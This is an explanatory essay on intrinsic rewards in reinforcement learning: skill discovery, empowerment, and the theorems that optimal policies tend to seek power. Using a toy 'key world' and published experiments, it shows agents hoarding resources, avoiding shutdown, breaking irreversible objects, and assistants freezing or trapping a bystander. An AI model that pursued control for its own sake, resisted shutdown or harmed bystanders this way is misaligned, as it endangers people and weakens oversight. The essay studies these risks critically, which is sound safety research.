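H(z) is an observer's uncertainty about the skill before seeing any state, and H(z|s) is the uncertainty left after seeing one. (Empowerment also uses mutual information, but between actions and later states.) According to the overview *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), the observer sees the final state in Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), the transitions between states in DADS, and every state visited in DIAYN.

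Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced DIAYN, which trains a policy and a classifier together:

1. The program picks one of K skills at random, and the policy performs it for an episode.
2. The classifier estimates from each visited state how likely each skill is. Its estimate for skill z is q(z|s).
3. The policy earns log q(z|s) − log p(z) for each state, where p(z) = 1/K is the chance of picking that skill.
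4. The classifier trains to recognise the skills, and the policy trains to make them easier to recognise.

The policy also earns a bonus for acting as randomly as possible within each skill. Because of this randomness, the skills must be some distance apart, or the classifier will confuse them.

In a simulated box, an agent learned six skills whose paths moved apart. A simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards and to do flips, and an ant-like robot learned to jump and to walk in curves. Some skills solved standard control problems whose rewards the agent had never received. In another test, the agent started in a narrow hallway where its skills overlapped. It learned to give up reward at first to reach a large room where they could separate. An agent could likewise fetch a key to reach a place with more space.

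### How many skills are enough?

Mutual information can't exceed H(z), which is log₂ K for K equally likely skills. Suppose the classifier in the key world sees only the final state. Up to three skills can reach this maximum without the key. Six skills can reach it without entering a locked room, because each can end in a different state outside, which gives log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. If a seventh skill also stays outside, it has to share a final state with another, and the total falls to 2.52 bits. If it enters a locked room, the total rises to log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits.

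Mutual information with a fixed number of skills is therefore a satiable objective. Once the classifier recognises every skill, the agent keeps earning reward for performing them, but a larger world or a second key can't raise that reward. The designer sets this limit by choosing K, the number of skills, whereas the limit on learning progress depends on how much there is to learn.

The bonus for random actions complicates this, because a key gives the agent more actions to choose from. If one of the six skills fetches the key and then enters a locked room at random, it is still easy to recognise, since no other skill goes there. It also earns a bonus for choosing among eight rooms, worth 0.3 bits at the weight of 0.1 that Eysenbach and colleagues used. They prove that in grid worlds the full objective has a single best solution, in which the skills divide all the states evenly. So DIAYN can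 favour using a key even when its skills would be distinguishable without one.

An agent that can change how often it practises each skill may end up with fewer skills. VIC learns these frequencies, and in the cheetah experiment it soon practised only a handful of skills. It practised the more distinctive skills more often, so only those got enough training to improve. DIAYN avoids this by keeping the frequencies equal.

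An agent can also gain many distinct skills without learning about its world. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, class skill discovery among the rewards that stand in for the value of information, but it can be a poor substitute. In an example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), one action gives the agent useful information, while two others only lead to distinguishable states. Two skills can achieve the best DIAYN score by each taking a different uninformative action. No pair of skills with the best score takes the informative action more than half the time.

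### Pushing skills further apart

The classifier needs only a detectable difference between skills. If one skill bends a robot's leg by 10 degrees and another by 12, a good classifier can tell them apart perfectly, and the robot earns no extra reward for going anywhere. Eysenbach and colleagues knew of this problem and hoped that random actions would push the skills apart.

That often wasn't enough. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained DIAYN and DADS with continuously varying skills, and the ant mostly learned to hold different poses. In the ant and cheetah environments, the agents ended closer to their starting states than a random policy did. Staying still makes a skill more predictable and therefore easier to recognise, so the objective can discourage movement.

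Their own method, LSD, rewards distance. A network φ places each state on a map, each skill z is a direction on that map, and the agent earns reward for moving in that direction:

reward = (φ(next state) − φ(state)) · z

The network could inflate the reward by mapping small movements to large distances, so LSD requires that two states are never further apart on the map than they actually are. To get more reward, the agent has to make larger changes to its actual state. Training alternates between improving the map and improving the policy.

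In a simple test, the agent was a point on a plane. After training in ten-step episodes, it had 100 steps to reach a random goal using its skills, without further training. LSD reached every goal when the goals lay within 40 units of the centre along each axis, and 92% when they lay within 80. DIAYN reached 41% of goals within 10 units and 5% of those within 80. A DIAYN variant whose policy didn't receive the agent's position as input reached 100% and 15% over the same two ranges. Distant goals favour LSD because it learns directions rather than destinations, but ordinary DIAYN's low success rate on nearby goals is harder to explain this way.

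Distance between raw states means little when the agent sees only images, because a flickering light can change more pixels than a long walk. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) instead measures the distance between two states by the smallest number of steps between them. The reward has the same form as LSD's, but its constraint keeps states one step apart within one unit of each other on the map. Because the map has few dimensions, it keeps the differences that take longest to cross, such as position on the floor, and drops most of the leg poses.

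The METRA paper compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments and ran the main comparisons eight times. METRA covered the most ground in most of them, and it was the only method that learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid around using camera images alone. Methods that reward novelty or state entropy failed to cover the floor even with the simulated ant, whose state is 29 numbers. Agents trained with those methods could keep finding new combinations of joint angles without going far. Similarly, OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents moved boxes less when the program counted more details as new.

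A later method, from *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026), exploits symmetries such as the ant's four similar legs and covers more of the floor than METRA. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues have reanalysed METRA as a form of mutual-information learning, which makes the contrast between the two less sharp. The log₂ K cap on mutual information still matters in practice, because METRA keeps rewarding distance after a classifier could already tell the skills apart.

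The key world shows how that affects the value of a key. Two skills reach the maximum mutual information of 1 bit if one ends in the exit and the other in the screen room, both without the key. These places are two steps apart. The screen room without the key and the locked room are three steps apart (return to the hall, pick up the key, enter the locked room), so METRA's objective favours a pair of skills in which one takes the key. That skill doesn't have to use the key, because ending in the screen room with it is also three steps from ending there without it.

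| Objective in the key world | Best possible score | What the best score requires |
|---|---|---|
| State entropy | 3.81 bits | Taking the key in 11 episodes out of 14 |
| Mutual information, 3 skills | 1.58 bits | Nothing |
| Mutual information, 6 skills | 2.58 bits | At least three skills that take the key |
| Mutual information, 7 skills | 2.81 bits | At least one skill that enters a locked room |
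| Mutual information, 14 skills | 3.81 bits | Eight skills that enter locked rooms |
| Distance, 2 skills | 3 steps apart | One skill that takes the key |

### Does spreading mean taking control?

Most experiments on skill discovery measure only where the robot goes. For METRA, the researchers ran 48 randomly chosen skills and counted the squares of floor that the robot crossed. This doesn't measure control, because a robot can run in every direction without changing the floor. To control something, an agent has to be able to change it when it chooses, and lasting control also means keeping that ability, possibly against others who want it.

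Experiments show that an agent can learn to move around without learning to handle objects. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) tested four methods on a robot arm with an object on a table. LSD, DIAYN and DADS learned to move the arm around, but only the paper's own method learned to handle the object in all three tasks, because it gives more weight to changes the agent finds hard to make. LSD did move the object in many directions in its own experiments, but there the researchers had restricted the skills to the object's state. Whether these rewards lead an agent to manipulate things therefore depends heavily on what counts as a different state.

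Like the novelty bonus for moving boxes, a coverage reward gives an agent no reason to keep an object. It even rewards the agent when the object ends up out of reach.

Irreversible changes are more of a concern. Suppose the hall of the key world also contains a vase, which the agent can break with one action but never mend. If the program counts the vase's condition, there are 28 final states, and an agent that covers them evenly breaks the vase in half of its episodes. Without resets, the objective gives the agent a reason to delay the damage but not to avoid it, because it would do best to keep the vase whole for half of its life, while it visits everything else, and then break it.

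A mutual-information reward requires the agent to break the vase only if there are more than 14 skills. METRA gives irreversible changes no special weight, because it measures the distance between two states in whichever direction is shorter. Breaking the vase takes one step, so it counts as a distance of one even though it can't be undone. The METRA paper acknowledges that this may not suit environments with many irreversible changes.

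### Safer skill discovery

An agent that tries to do as many different things as possible will probably do some harmful ones. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) argues that researchers should address this and uses people's preferences to steer the skills, for instance towards pushing a box around a room or away from hazardous areas. It also reports that setting one of the method's weights to a negative value can produce skills that go against human values. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) steers the skills with large pretrained models instead.

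A stricter approach is to forbid certain states. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025), a robot learns skills in the real world, where a fall could damage it. The user defines a score that is zero or below in safe states and positive in all others, and every skill must keep its expected discounted total at zero or below. If safe states have negative scores, a skill could in principle offset a brief unsafe moment by being safe the rest of the time.

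Such a constraint could also limit acquisition. If the designer of the key world labeled holding the key unsafe and gave every safe state a cost of zero, only three final states would remain. The agent could then learn at most three fully distinguishable skills. But this works only for resources the designer has thought to list.

Unsafe skills can also be useful as training examples. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) trains a varied set of skills without a task, sorts the resulting behaviour into attempts that reach the goal and attempts that break a constraint, and then uses both to train a safe controller.

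### Language models

Language-model agents rarely discover skills this way. In *SoK*, a survey of agent skills, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe unsupervised discovery as an open question, since current systems mostly depend on preset curricula or demonstrations.

Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, applied mutual information to answering maths questions. They put a strategy number from 1 to 5 in front of each question and rewarded the model for answers that depended on the number:

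reward = Σ log [p(token, given this strategy) / average p(token) over all five strategies]

The sum runs over the tokens, the pieces of text that the model produces. The hope is that five different attempts will succeed more often than five similar ones. The table shows the change, relative to the original model, in the share of school maths problems solved within five attempts.

| Model | Trained for correct answers | Trained for correct and varied answers |
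|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | +3.8% | +7.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | +2.8% | +3.6% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +5.2% | −9.8% |

Rewarding variety alone, with no information about which answers were correct, still improved Qwen by 5.2%. The benefit didn't extend to a programming test, and using more than five strategies didn't help significantly. Because the reward compares exact tokens, a model could earn some of it by rewording the same solution, but a version that compared meanings didn't help. The model collects nothing by answering in five ways, so the experiment doesn't test whether rewarding variety leads to acquisition.

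Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, worked with agents that act over many steps, such as finding and moving objects in a simulated house described in text. They considered maximising state entropy directly but worried that it would draw the agent into varied, irrelevant behaviour. Instead, they subtract a small penalty, c, whenever the agent receives an observation it has already had in that episode. If an episode has L observations, n of them distinct, the total is

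−c × (L − n)

For a fixed episode length, minimising the penalty is the same as maximising the number of distinct observations. But the total reward from the penalty can never rise above zero, so an agent that finishes its task in three steps without repeating an observation does as well as one that explores its whole environment first.

To isolate the penalty's effect, they trained two copies of a small language model for 100 steps with the same settings, one with the penalty and one without, and tested both in unfamiliar houses. The penalty cut repeated observations from 61.8% of steps to 36.6% and raised the number of places the agent visited per episode from 4.9 to 6.9. The agent trained with the penalty found the object it needed in 85.9% of episodes, compared with 64.8% for the agent trained without it.

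After longer training, Dupty and colleagues' agent completed 94.0% of the household tasks. It took about 22 steps per episode, compared with 32 for a strong rival method, so wider searching didn't mean longer episodes. When the rival failed, it had mostly been repeating itself, whereas Dupty and colleagues' agent kept exploring new states until it ran out of steps. The agent hadn't finished its task in those failed episodes, so we can't tell from them whether it would have kept exploring after finishing.

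## Is maximising empowerment the same as seeking power?

Most intrinsic rewards depend on what an agent does, such as the places it visits or the skills it performs, but empowerment depends on what the agent could do next, even if it never does it. Rewarding empowerment therefore gives an agent a reason to keep a key after it has seen every room, while a count bonus does not.

### Control measured in bits

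Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They based it on channel capacity, an idea from communications engineering that means the most information a noisy line can carry from a sender to a receiver. Here the agent's actions are the message, and the later state of the world is what arrives:

empowerment(s) = max I(a; s′)

In this formula, a is a sequence of n actions starting from state s, s′ is the resulting state, and I is the mutual information between a and s′. The maximum is over every probability distribution over action sequences, including ones the agent would never use. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n actions.

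The table gives the values for the key world, where having the key counts as part of the state.

| Where the agent is | One action ahead | Two actions ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, without the key | log₂ 4 = 2 bits | log₂ 14 = 3.81 bits |
| Hall, with the key | log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits | log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits |
| A locked room | log₂ 2 = 1 bit | log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits |
| Screen room, without the key | log₂ 2 = 1 bit | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
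| Exit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Suppose the agent's reward at each step is the one-step empowerment of the state it reaches, with γ = 0.9. Picking up the key and standing in the hall for ever is worth 3.46/(1 − 0.9) = 34.6, compared with 20 for standing there without the key and nothing for leaving through the exit. The agent should take the key but never use it, because entering a locked room would cut its options from eleven to two.

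A task reward doesn't necessarily get the agent to leave. If leaving earns a reward of 1 and the designer adds empowerment as a bonus with weight β, the agent leaves only if β is below about 0.029. With a larger weight, it never finishes the task.

An agent rewarded for empowerment two actions ahead does best to stand next to the key and leave it there instead. From the hall without the key, it can reach all 14 states, including the three in which it doesn't have the key. Once it picks up the key, it can't put it down, so it can no longer reach those three. The agent still stays in the building, but it keeps the opportunity to take the key rather than taking it. Whether empowerment rewards holding a resource or just having access to it can therefore depend on a horizon that the designer chose for convenience.

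Empowerment avoids the noisy-TV problem. The agent's actions don't affect which image the screen shows, so the images add nothing to its empowerment.

The incentive to acquire more also weakens as the agent gains options, because doubling the number of reachable states always adds just one bit. A second key that opened eleven more rooms would raise the agent's one-step empowerment from 3.46 to 4.46 bits. The reward for keeping the options it already has doesn't weaken over time.

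### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner's theorems concern agents with ordinary goals, for which control is only a means. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define POWER as an agent's average ability to achieve goals drawn from some distribution:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest return the agent can get from state s for a given goal. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and the formula subtracts it because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

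Suppose the goal in the key world is equally likely to be any of the ten side rooms, and the agent earns 1 for each step it spends in the right one. With γ = 0.9, POWER is 1 in the hall with the key, 0.92 in the hall without it, and 0.1 in the exit, where the agent can achieve only one of the ten goals. Ranking the three states by one-step empowerment gives the same order.

The theorems show when optimal policies tend to keep options open. Their main condition is a symmetry in which one set of options contains a copy of another, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. The agent in the key world can settle in any of 14 states, 3 without the key and 11 with it. The condition holds because the 3 states without the key can swap labels with 3 of the 11 states with it.

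"Most goals" also has a precise meaning. It means most of the ways to shuffle 14 rewards among the 14 states, whatever the rewards are, provided one is higher than all the others. An agent that maximises its average reward over an endless run will settle in the state with the highest reward. In 11 of every 14 shufflings, the agent can reach that state only by taking the key, so most goals favour taking it. In 12 of every 14, that state is somewhere other than the exit, so even more goals favour staying in the building.

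Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for average reward, and they prove related results that hold for every discount factor but require stricter symmetries. If shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, optimal policies for most reward functions avoid it. The researchers also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Their proofs cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable worlds, and they caution that learned policies are rarely optimal.

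### Trained policies and retargetability

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* removes the need for optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) consider any process that turns settings, such as a reward function, into a choice. The process is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if, whenever its settings lead it to choose A, some shuffling of those settings would make it choose B. If each set of settings that leads to A has n shuffled versions that lead to B, with no overlap between them, then at least n times as many shufflings lead to B as to A. In the key world, a process that picks the highest-reward state is retargetable with n = 3, because the 11 states with the key contain three separate copies of the 3 without it.

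Many processes are retargetable, including some that are far from optimal. A program that picks an outcome at random is retargetable to a larger set of outcomes because the larger set always has the higher probability, but a program that makes the same choice whatever its settings is not retargetable.

This theorem gives exploration an indirect role in power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli consider training an agent in Montezuma's Revenge with a different reward for each type of item it holds at the end. The first room contains a key, and a sword lies a few rooms away. If the key is worth more than the sword, an agent that can reach either may stay in the first room. Swapping the two rewards makes it leave to get the sword. But DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, can't learn to leave the first room whatever the reward, so swapping rewards makes no difference. Turner and Tadepalli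 expect Go-Explore to be much more retargetable because it finds more of the level.

An exploration bonus could therefore make acquisition more likely without making the trained policy more inclined to explore, because it helps the agent discover during training that a resource is useful for the task. But Turner and Tadepalli only speculate that better training methods are more retargetable. Their theorem also gives every reward function equal weight, whereas developers choose reward functions deliberately.

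### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

Turner and colleagues give several cases where empowerment is a poor guide to an agent's control over its future. In one, a state's empowerment alternates depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it doesn't converge as the number of steps grows. POWER uses the agent's discount factor, γ, instead of a fixed horizon, and it converges as γ approaches 1.

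In a second case, empowerment misses the agent's ability to combine outcomes. Two buildings each have a left and a right room that lead to a left and a right garden. In the first building, each room opens only onto the garden on its own side. In the second, each room opens onto both. In either building, the agent can be in two places after one step and two places after two steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit at each horizon. But an agent that wants to visit the left room and then the right garden can do so only in the second building. POWER is higher there because it depends on every place the agent visits along the way. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the agent's influence over whole paths could repair empowerment.

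POWER isn't a perfect guide to behaviour either. In another small world, one action leads to a POWER of 0.75 and another to 0.67, yet the first is optimal for only a third of goals. This can happen because POWER is an average over goals, so large gains for a few can outweigh small losses for many.

### Control as a means and control as the goal

Power is useful to an agent with a task until the task requires giving some of it up. To reach the fifth locked room, the agent has to leave the hall, and its one-step empowerment drops from 3.46 bits to 1. It accepts the loss because its task is to reach that room. An agent rewarded for empowerment has no other goal to give up its options for.

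Turner's theorems therefore don't show whether an empowerment reward is harmless or dangerous, because they average over goals, and the designer of an empowerment reward has already chosen one. The main objections to the theorems don't show this either, and some of them are weaker when designers reward control directly.

Thorstad objects that agents won't necessarily pursue everything that would help them. Money would help Thorstad in many ways, for example, but Thorstad wouldn't necessarily rob a bank to get it, even if sure of getting away with it. Thorstad argues that supporting fears of catastrophe requires the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

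Rewarding empowerment makes control worth having even without a further goal. This closes much of the gap between control being useful and an agent pursuing it, but it doesn't establish the claim about catastrophe. An agent with several rewards still has to trade them off, as the agent in the key world does when β is small, and a trained policy may not pursue what its reward favours.

Thorstad's objection to the shuffling argument has the least force against empowerment rewards, because they make control the goal without any shuffling. The objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, so we can infer little about what it will do from the fact that shuffled versions of those goals would favour power. Thorstad's example is a person deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. One can list many other crimes and shuffle the person's values among them, but this doesn't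 make it likely that they could easily have turned out a criminal.

Thorstad also objects that if the counting argument holds, designers could easily remove the threat. They could replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state might be an internal process such as counting sheep. By the counting argument, most reward functions would then favour Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead treat all those states as more or less the same, then counting states is a bad way to predict behaviour.

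An agent rewarded for empowerment can't dismiss Dreamland so easily. If the exit led to a hundred rooms, each one step from every other, with no way back, the agent would have 6.64 bits of one-step empowerment there and only 3.46 in the hall with the key, so it should leave the hall at once. Designers could perhaps use this to satisfy an empowerment reward with a harmless playground, provided that the program counts the playground's states as different and the world outside doesn't offer more control. The example also shows how little such a reward may have to do with power in the ordinary sense, since the agent scores higher when it can move between a hundred empty rooms than when it holds the key to eight real ones.

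Thorstad's remaining objection is that the theorems support a claim about avoiding shutdown, which isn't the same as seeking control over people. An agent rewarded for empowerment has a direct reason to avoid shutdown, since its empowerment would then be zero. Whether it has a reason to take control away from others depends on its surroundings. Gallow's work, as Thorstad reports it, suggests that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. This could also be true of empowerment if people responded to the agent in many different ways. But people can also obstruct the agent, and the reward gives no weight to their interests.

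### How much of the thesis survives?

Tarsney partly defends the claim that power is useful for most goals. He considers agents that maximise expected utility and whose goals are drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance. If one position lets such an agent bring about all the sets of outcome probabilities that another does, and others too, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first position. If that position also lets the agent improve on those probabilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival and free information usually bring at least the first kind of advantage, and an all-purpose resource such as money may bring the second.

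Gallow objects that a similar definition makes the value of power trivial. Tarsney accepts that the results are elementary but points out that they have consequences for behaviour: for example, an agent may accept some risk of a bad outcome for the chance of a more powerful position. The more serious limitation is that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option contains everything the other offers.

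Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. The proof uses a choice like one between two lifts, each of which takes the agent to one of ten rooms. The first lets the agent rule out one room, then takes it to one of the other nine at random. The second lets the agent choose one room, which becomes three times as likely as each of the others.

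| | Rule out one room | Favour one room |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if only one room is good | 11% | 25% |
| Chance of success if only one room is bad | 100% | 92% |
| Empowerment | 0.152 bits | 0.133 bits |

The second lift is better for an agent that wants to reach one particular room, and the first is better for an agent that wants to avoid one. Which lift gives more useful power therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common. The first lift has slightly higher empowerment either way, so an agent rewarded for empowerment would choose it even if every task were to reach one particular room, for which the second lift is more than twice as good.

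This makes an empowerment maximiser more predictable than an agent with unknown goals. Anyone who knows its horizon and how it describes the state can calculate what it should do, whereas Tarsney's random agent may have no predictable choice. Tarsney makes an exception for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every such agent would want that power, unless getting it meant giving up a lot or the agent's prospects were already good. Where nobody can get close to such control, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what AI agents will do.

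### Do universal agents maximise empowerment?

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) makes the stronger claim that an ideally intelligent agent seeks power both as a means to reward and as a direct result of maximising empowerment. If that were right, such an agent would seek control for its own sake even if its designers hadn't added an empowerment reward.

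Hayashi and Takahashi start from AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable environment, weights each by how well it fits the evidence, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. A variant, Self-AIXI, learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty for the divergence between those predictions, ζ, and the optimal policy, π*. The divergence is zero when the two match and positive otherwise.

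They then turn to variational empowerment, an approximation that researchers use because the exact quantity is hard to compute. It replaces the true probability that certain actions led to an outcome with a learned estimate. Hayashi and Takahashi derive

variational empowerment = mutual information − divergence between π* and ζ

As Self-AIXI learns, the divergence falls to zero. "Universal AI Maximizes Variational Empowerment" treats this as equivalent to variational empowerment reaching its maximum and concludes that the agent maximises empowerment.

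That conclusion doesn't follow. When the divergence reaches zero, variational empowerment equals the mutual information, which maximises the expression only in the sense that no better estimate exists for the agent's current behaviour. Zero divergence doesn't make the mutual information large or give the agent a reason to move to a state where it would be larger.

The key world is a counterexample. If the only reward is 1 for entering the exit, the optimal policy goes straight there. Once Self-AIXI has learned to predict this, the divergence is zero. The mutual information between the agent's action and the next state is also zero, because the agent always takes the same action. Empowerment, however, is defined as the maximum of this mutual information over all the ways of choosing actions. By that definition, the hall has 2 bits of empowerment whatever the agent does, and the agent still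 loses this by walking into the exit.

The earlier step that introduces the divergence also has a problem. Hayashi and Takahashi set the probability of the agent's actions given the outcome equal to the product of the optimal policy's probabilities for those actions. With a single action, this product is the probability that the policy would take that action, before the outcome is known. If the two probabilities are equal, the outcome gives no information about the action, so the mutual information, which the agent is supposed to maximise, is zero.

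They also describe an agent choosing between two regions that offer the same short-term reward, one of which gives it more control. They argue that an agent interested only in reward might be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment would prefer the region with more control. This is true, but the second agent already has an empowerment drive. AIXI would choose the region with more control if it expected more reward there later, which is the ordinary instrumental argument.

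Hayashi and Takahashi ran no experiments, so the claim depends on the derivation. They also connect AIXI to active inference, a theory in which agents act partly to reduce uncertainty, but that wouldn't fix this step. They suggest that if designers added an explicit empowerment bonus, they could reduce its weight over time until ordinary reward dominated. The objective would eventually stop favouring control for its own sake.

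### Rewarding an assistant for someone else's control

A designer can also reward an AI assistant for a person's empowerment instead of its own. One advantage is that the assistant doesn't have to guess what the person wants, because more control over their surroundings lets them pursue whatever goal they have. Du and colleagues proposed such an objective in 2020. As a simple stand-in for empowerment, they measure how much the person's final state would vary if the person acted at random for several steps. Myers and colleagues developed another version in 2024, based on effective empowerment. This measures the information that passes from a person's actions to later states under their actual behaviour, rather than the maximum possible.

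Work on these objectives had mostly considered one assistant and one person. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) added a bystander. In its simulated grids, the user and the bystander each earn a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. Neither person's reward reduces the other's, and both can stand on the same goal square. The user starts in a corner, trapped by boxes that the assistant can rearrange. The assistant doesn't know either person's goal. Its only reward is the user's estimated empowerment or one of three alternatives: Du and colleagues' measure, the number of places the user could reach, or the entropy of those places.

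The researchers used four grids that gave the assistant different abilities:

- In the first, it could push and pull boxes next to it.
- In the second, it could only push them.
- In the third, it had no body and could move any box.
- In the fourth, it could also freeze the bystander for four steps.

The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in all four grids, whichever of the four objectives it had. In the first grid, it freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway, which trapped the bystander. The user would have been just as well off if the assistant had simply moved aside. The assistant could have pulled the box back but never did. In the fourth grid, it froze the bystander more and more often as training went on, even though its reward had no term for the bystander.

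One likely reason is that the two people can't walk through each other. If a bystander may be in the way, the user's actions have less reliable results, so freezing the bystander or shutting them out of a hallway can increase the user's control. Tarsney describes the opposite case, in which friends ordering pizza are each willing to accept whatever toppings another suggests. Each friend has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. One person's power reduces another's when they want different things and won't give way, or when they need the same hallway.

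Yang and colleagues then created 110 versions of the first grid by moving the key and the goals. An assistant rewarded for the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where it stopped the assistant from blocking the way with the box. All 110 versions share the same walls, boxes and starting positions, and the assistant's reward ignores the goals, so moving the goals left its problem largely unchanged. The result is good evidence that the harm doesn't depend on the two people wanting conflicting things, but weak evidence about how often it would happen in other buildings. Yang and colleagues point out that the harm requires a bottleneck and that they designed their grids to include one.

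These assistants don't collect anything for themselves. The objective gives them no reason to hold a key that the user could hold instead. But it does give them a reason to control anything that affects the user's options, including other people. Yang and colleagues did not remove the reward to see whether an assistant would go on blocking hallways or freezing people without it.

Yang and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the two people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had caused harm, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect on it in the rest. The bystander earned more reward than with the original assistant, but the user earned significantly less. They doubt that the approach would work well with many bystanders, since the assistant would have to know what each could do.

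Rewarding the assistant for the sum of people's empowerment doesn't protect each person, either. Suppose two people are in the hall of the key world and either could pick up the key, so each has 2 bits of one-step empowerment. If the assistant gives the key to one of them, that person's empowerment rises to 3.46 bits. The other person can now only stay, enter the exit or enter the screen room, so their empowerment falls to 1.58 bits. The total rises from 4 bits to 5.04, and the assistant earns the same reward whichever person gets the key.

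## What does an agent rewarded for information seek?

Empowerment rewards an agent for what it could do, whether or not it learns anything. Information gain rewards what the agent learns, whether or not this gives it more control. It measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs:

information gain = Σ new belief × log₂(new belief / old belief)

The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, runs over all the hypotheses the agent is considering. When choosing an action, the agent uses the gain it expects on average, since it doesn't yet know what it will observe.

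Suppose a lamp is in one of the eight locked rooms of the key world, and the agent knows everything else about the building. With eight equally likely places, it has 3 bits of uncertainty. If the first room it searches contains the lamp, it gains all 3 bits. If the room is empty, seven places remain and it gains log₂(8/7) = 0.19 bits. The expected gain is therefore

1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19 = 0.54 bits

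The agent gains no information from the screen, because it already knows that the eight images are equally likely and no image changes its beliefs. The expected information from searching a room rises as other rooms are ruled out, reaching one bit when only two are left. Once the agent knows where the lamp is, it can't gain any more information from anything in the building.

With γ = 0.9, it is worth 1.70 bits to fetch the key and search until the lamp's location is certain. The key is therefore valuable only while the agent can still learn something from the locked rooms. The agent never has a reason to take the lamp, because it receives the whole reward once it knows where the lamp is.

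An information bonus can also delay a task without preventing it. If leaving through the exit earns a reward of 1, an agent whose information bonus has a weight above about 0.36 searches first, then leaves. An empowerment bonus with a weight of only 0.03 would keep it in the building for ever.

Information gain counts all bits equally, including useless ones. Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information as how much it raises the return an ideal agent could expect. For an agent whose task is to leave, the lamp's location has no value by this measure, but finding the lamp still earns the full 3 bits.

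### How VIME trains a policy

Exact beliefs over every possible world are usually impossible to compute. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, approximate them with a Bayesian neural network, which stores a mean and a spread for each of its weights instead of a single number. The spread expresses how unsure the network is. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts, and the program stores what happened.
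2. For each transition, the program calculates how far that one observation would shift the network's distribution over its weights.
3. It adds this shift, multiplied by a constant η, to the task reward.
4. It trains the network on stored transitions, and trains the policy on the combined reward with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The policy is rewarded for the information it actually gains, so on its first attempt in the key world it would receive a reward of 3 bits for finding the lamp and 0.19 bits for finding an empty room.

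Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, such as driving a weak car out of a valley and making a cheetah run five units forward. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goal. Agents given a bonus for prediction error also did poorly, while those using VIME reached the goal in most cases. VIME agents also made progress on a harder task, in which a two-link swimming robot must learn to move before it can reach any apples. When η was too high, the agents explored so much that they neglected the task.

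These tests measured task reward, so they show that information gain helps agents find rewards, but not what else the agents would collect. VIME also divides each gain by a typical recent gain, which raises the rescaling problem again. Houthooft and colleagues still expect the bonus to lose its influence, because every observation yields roughly the same tiny gain once the network has learned everything. That happens only if the differences between gains shrink faster than the typical gain does.

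### Epistemic value in active inference

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed to explain the brain. An agent built on it scores each possible plan by its expected free energy and picks the plan with the lowest score:

expected free energy = −(expected log-probability of outcomes under the agent's preferences) − (expected information gain)

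The preferences are a probability distribution that gives higher probabilities to outcomes the agent favours. The information term is called epistemic value. Both terms are in the same units, so the strength of the preferences acts as a bonus weight.

Suppose an agent is in the hall with the key and looks one step ahead. If its preferences make the exit twice as probable as a locked room, the exit has an advantage of 1 bit. This outweighs the 0.54 bits of information in the first locked room, so the agent leaves. If the exit is only 1.4 times as probable, its advantage is 0.49 bits, so the agent searches.

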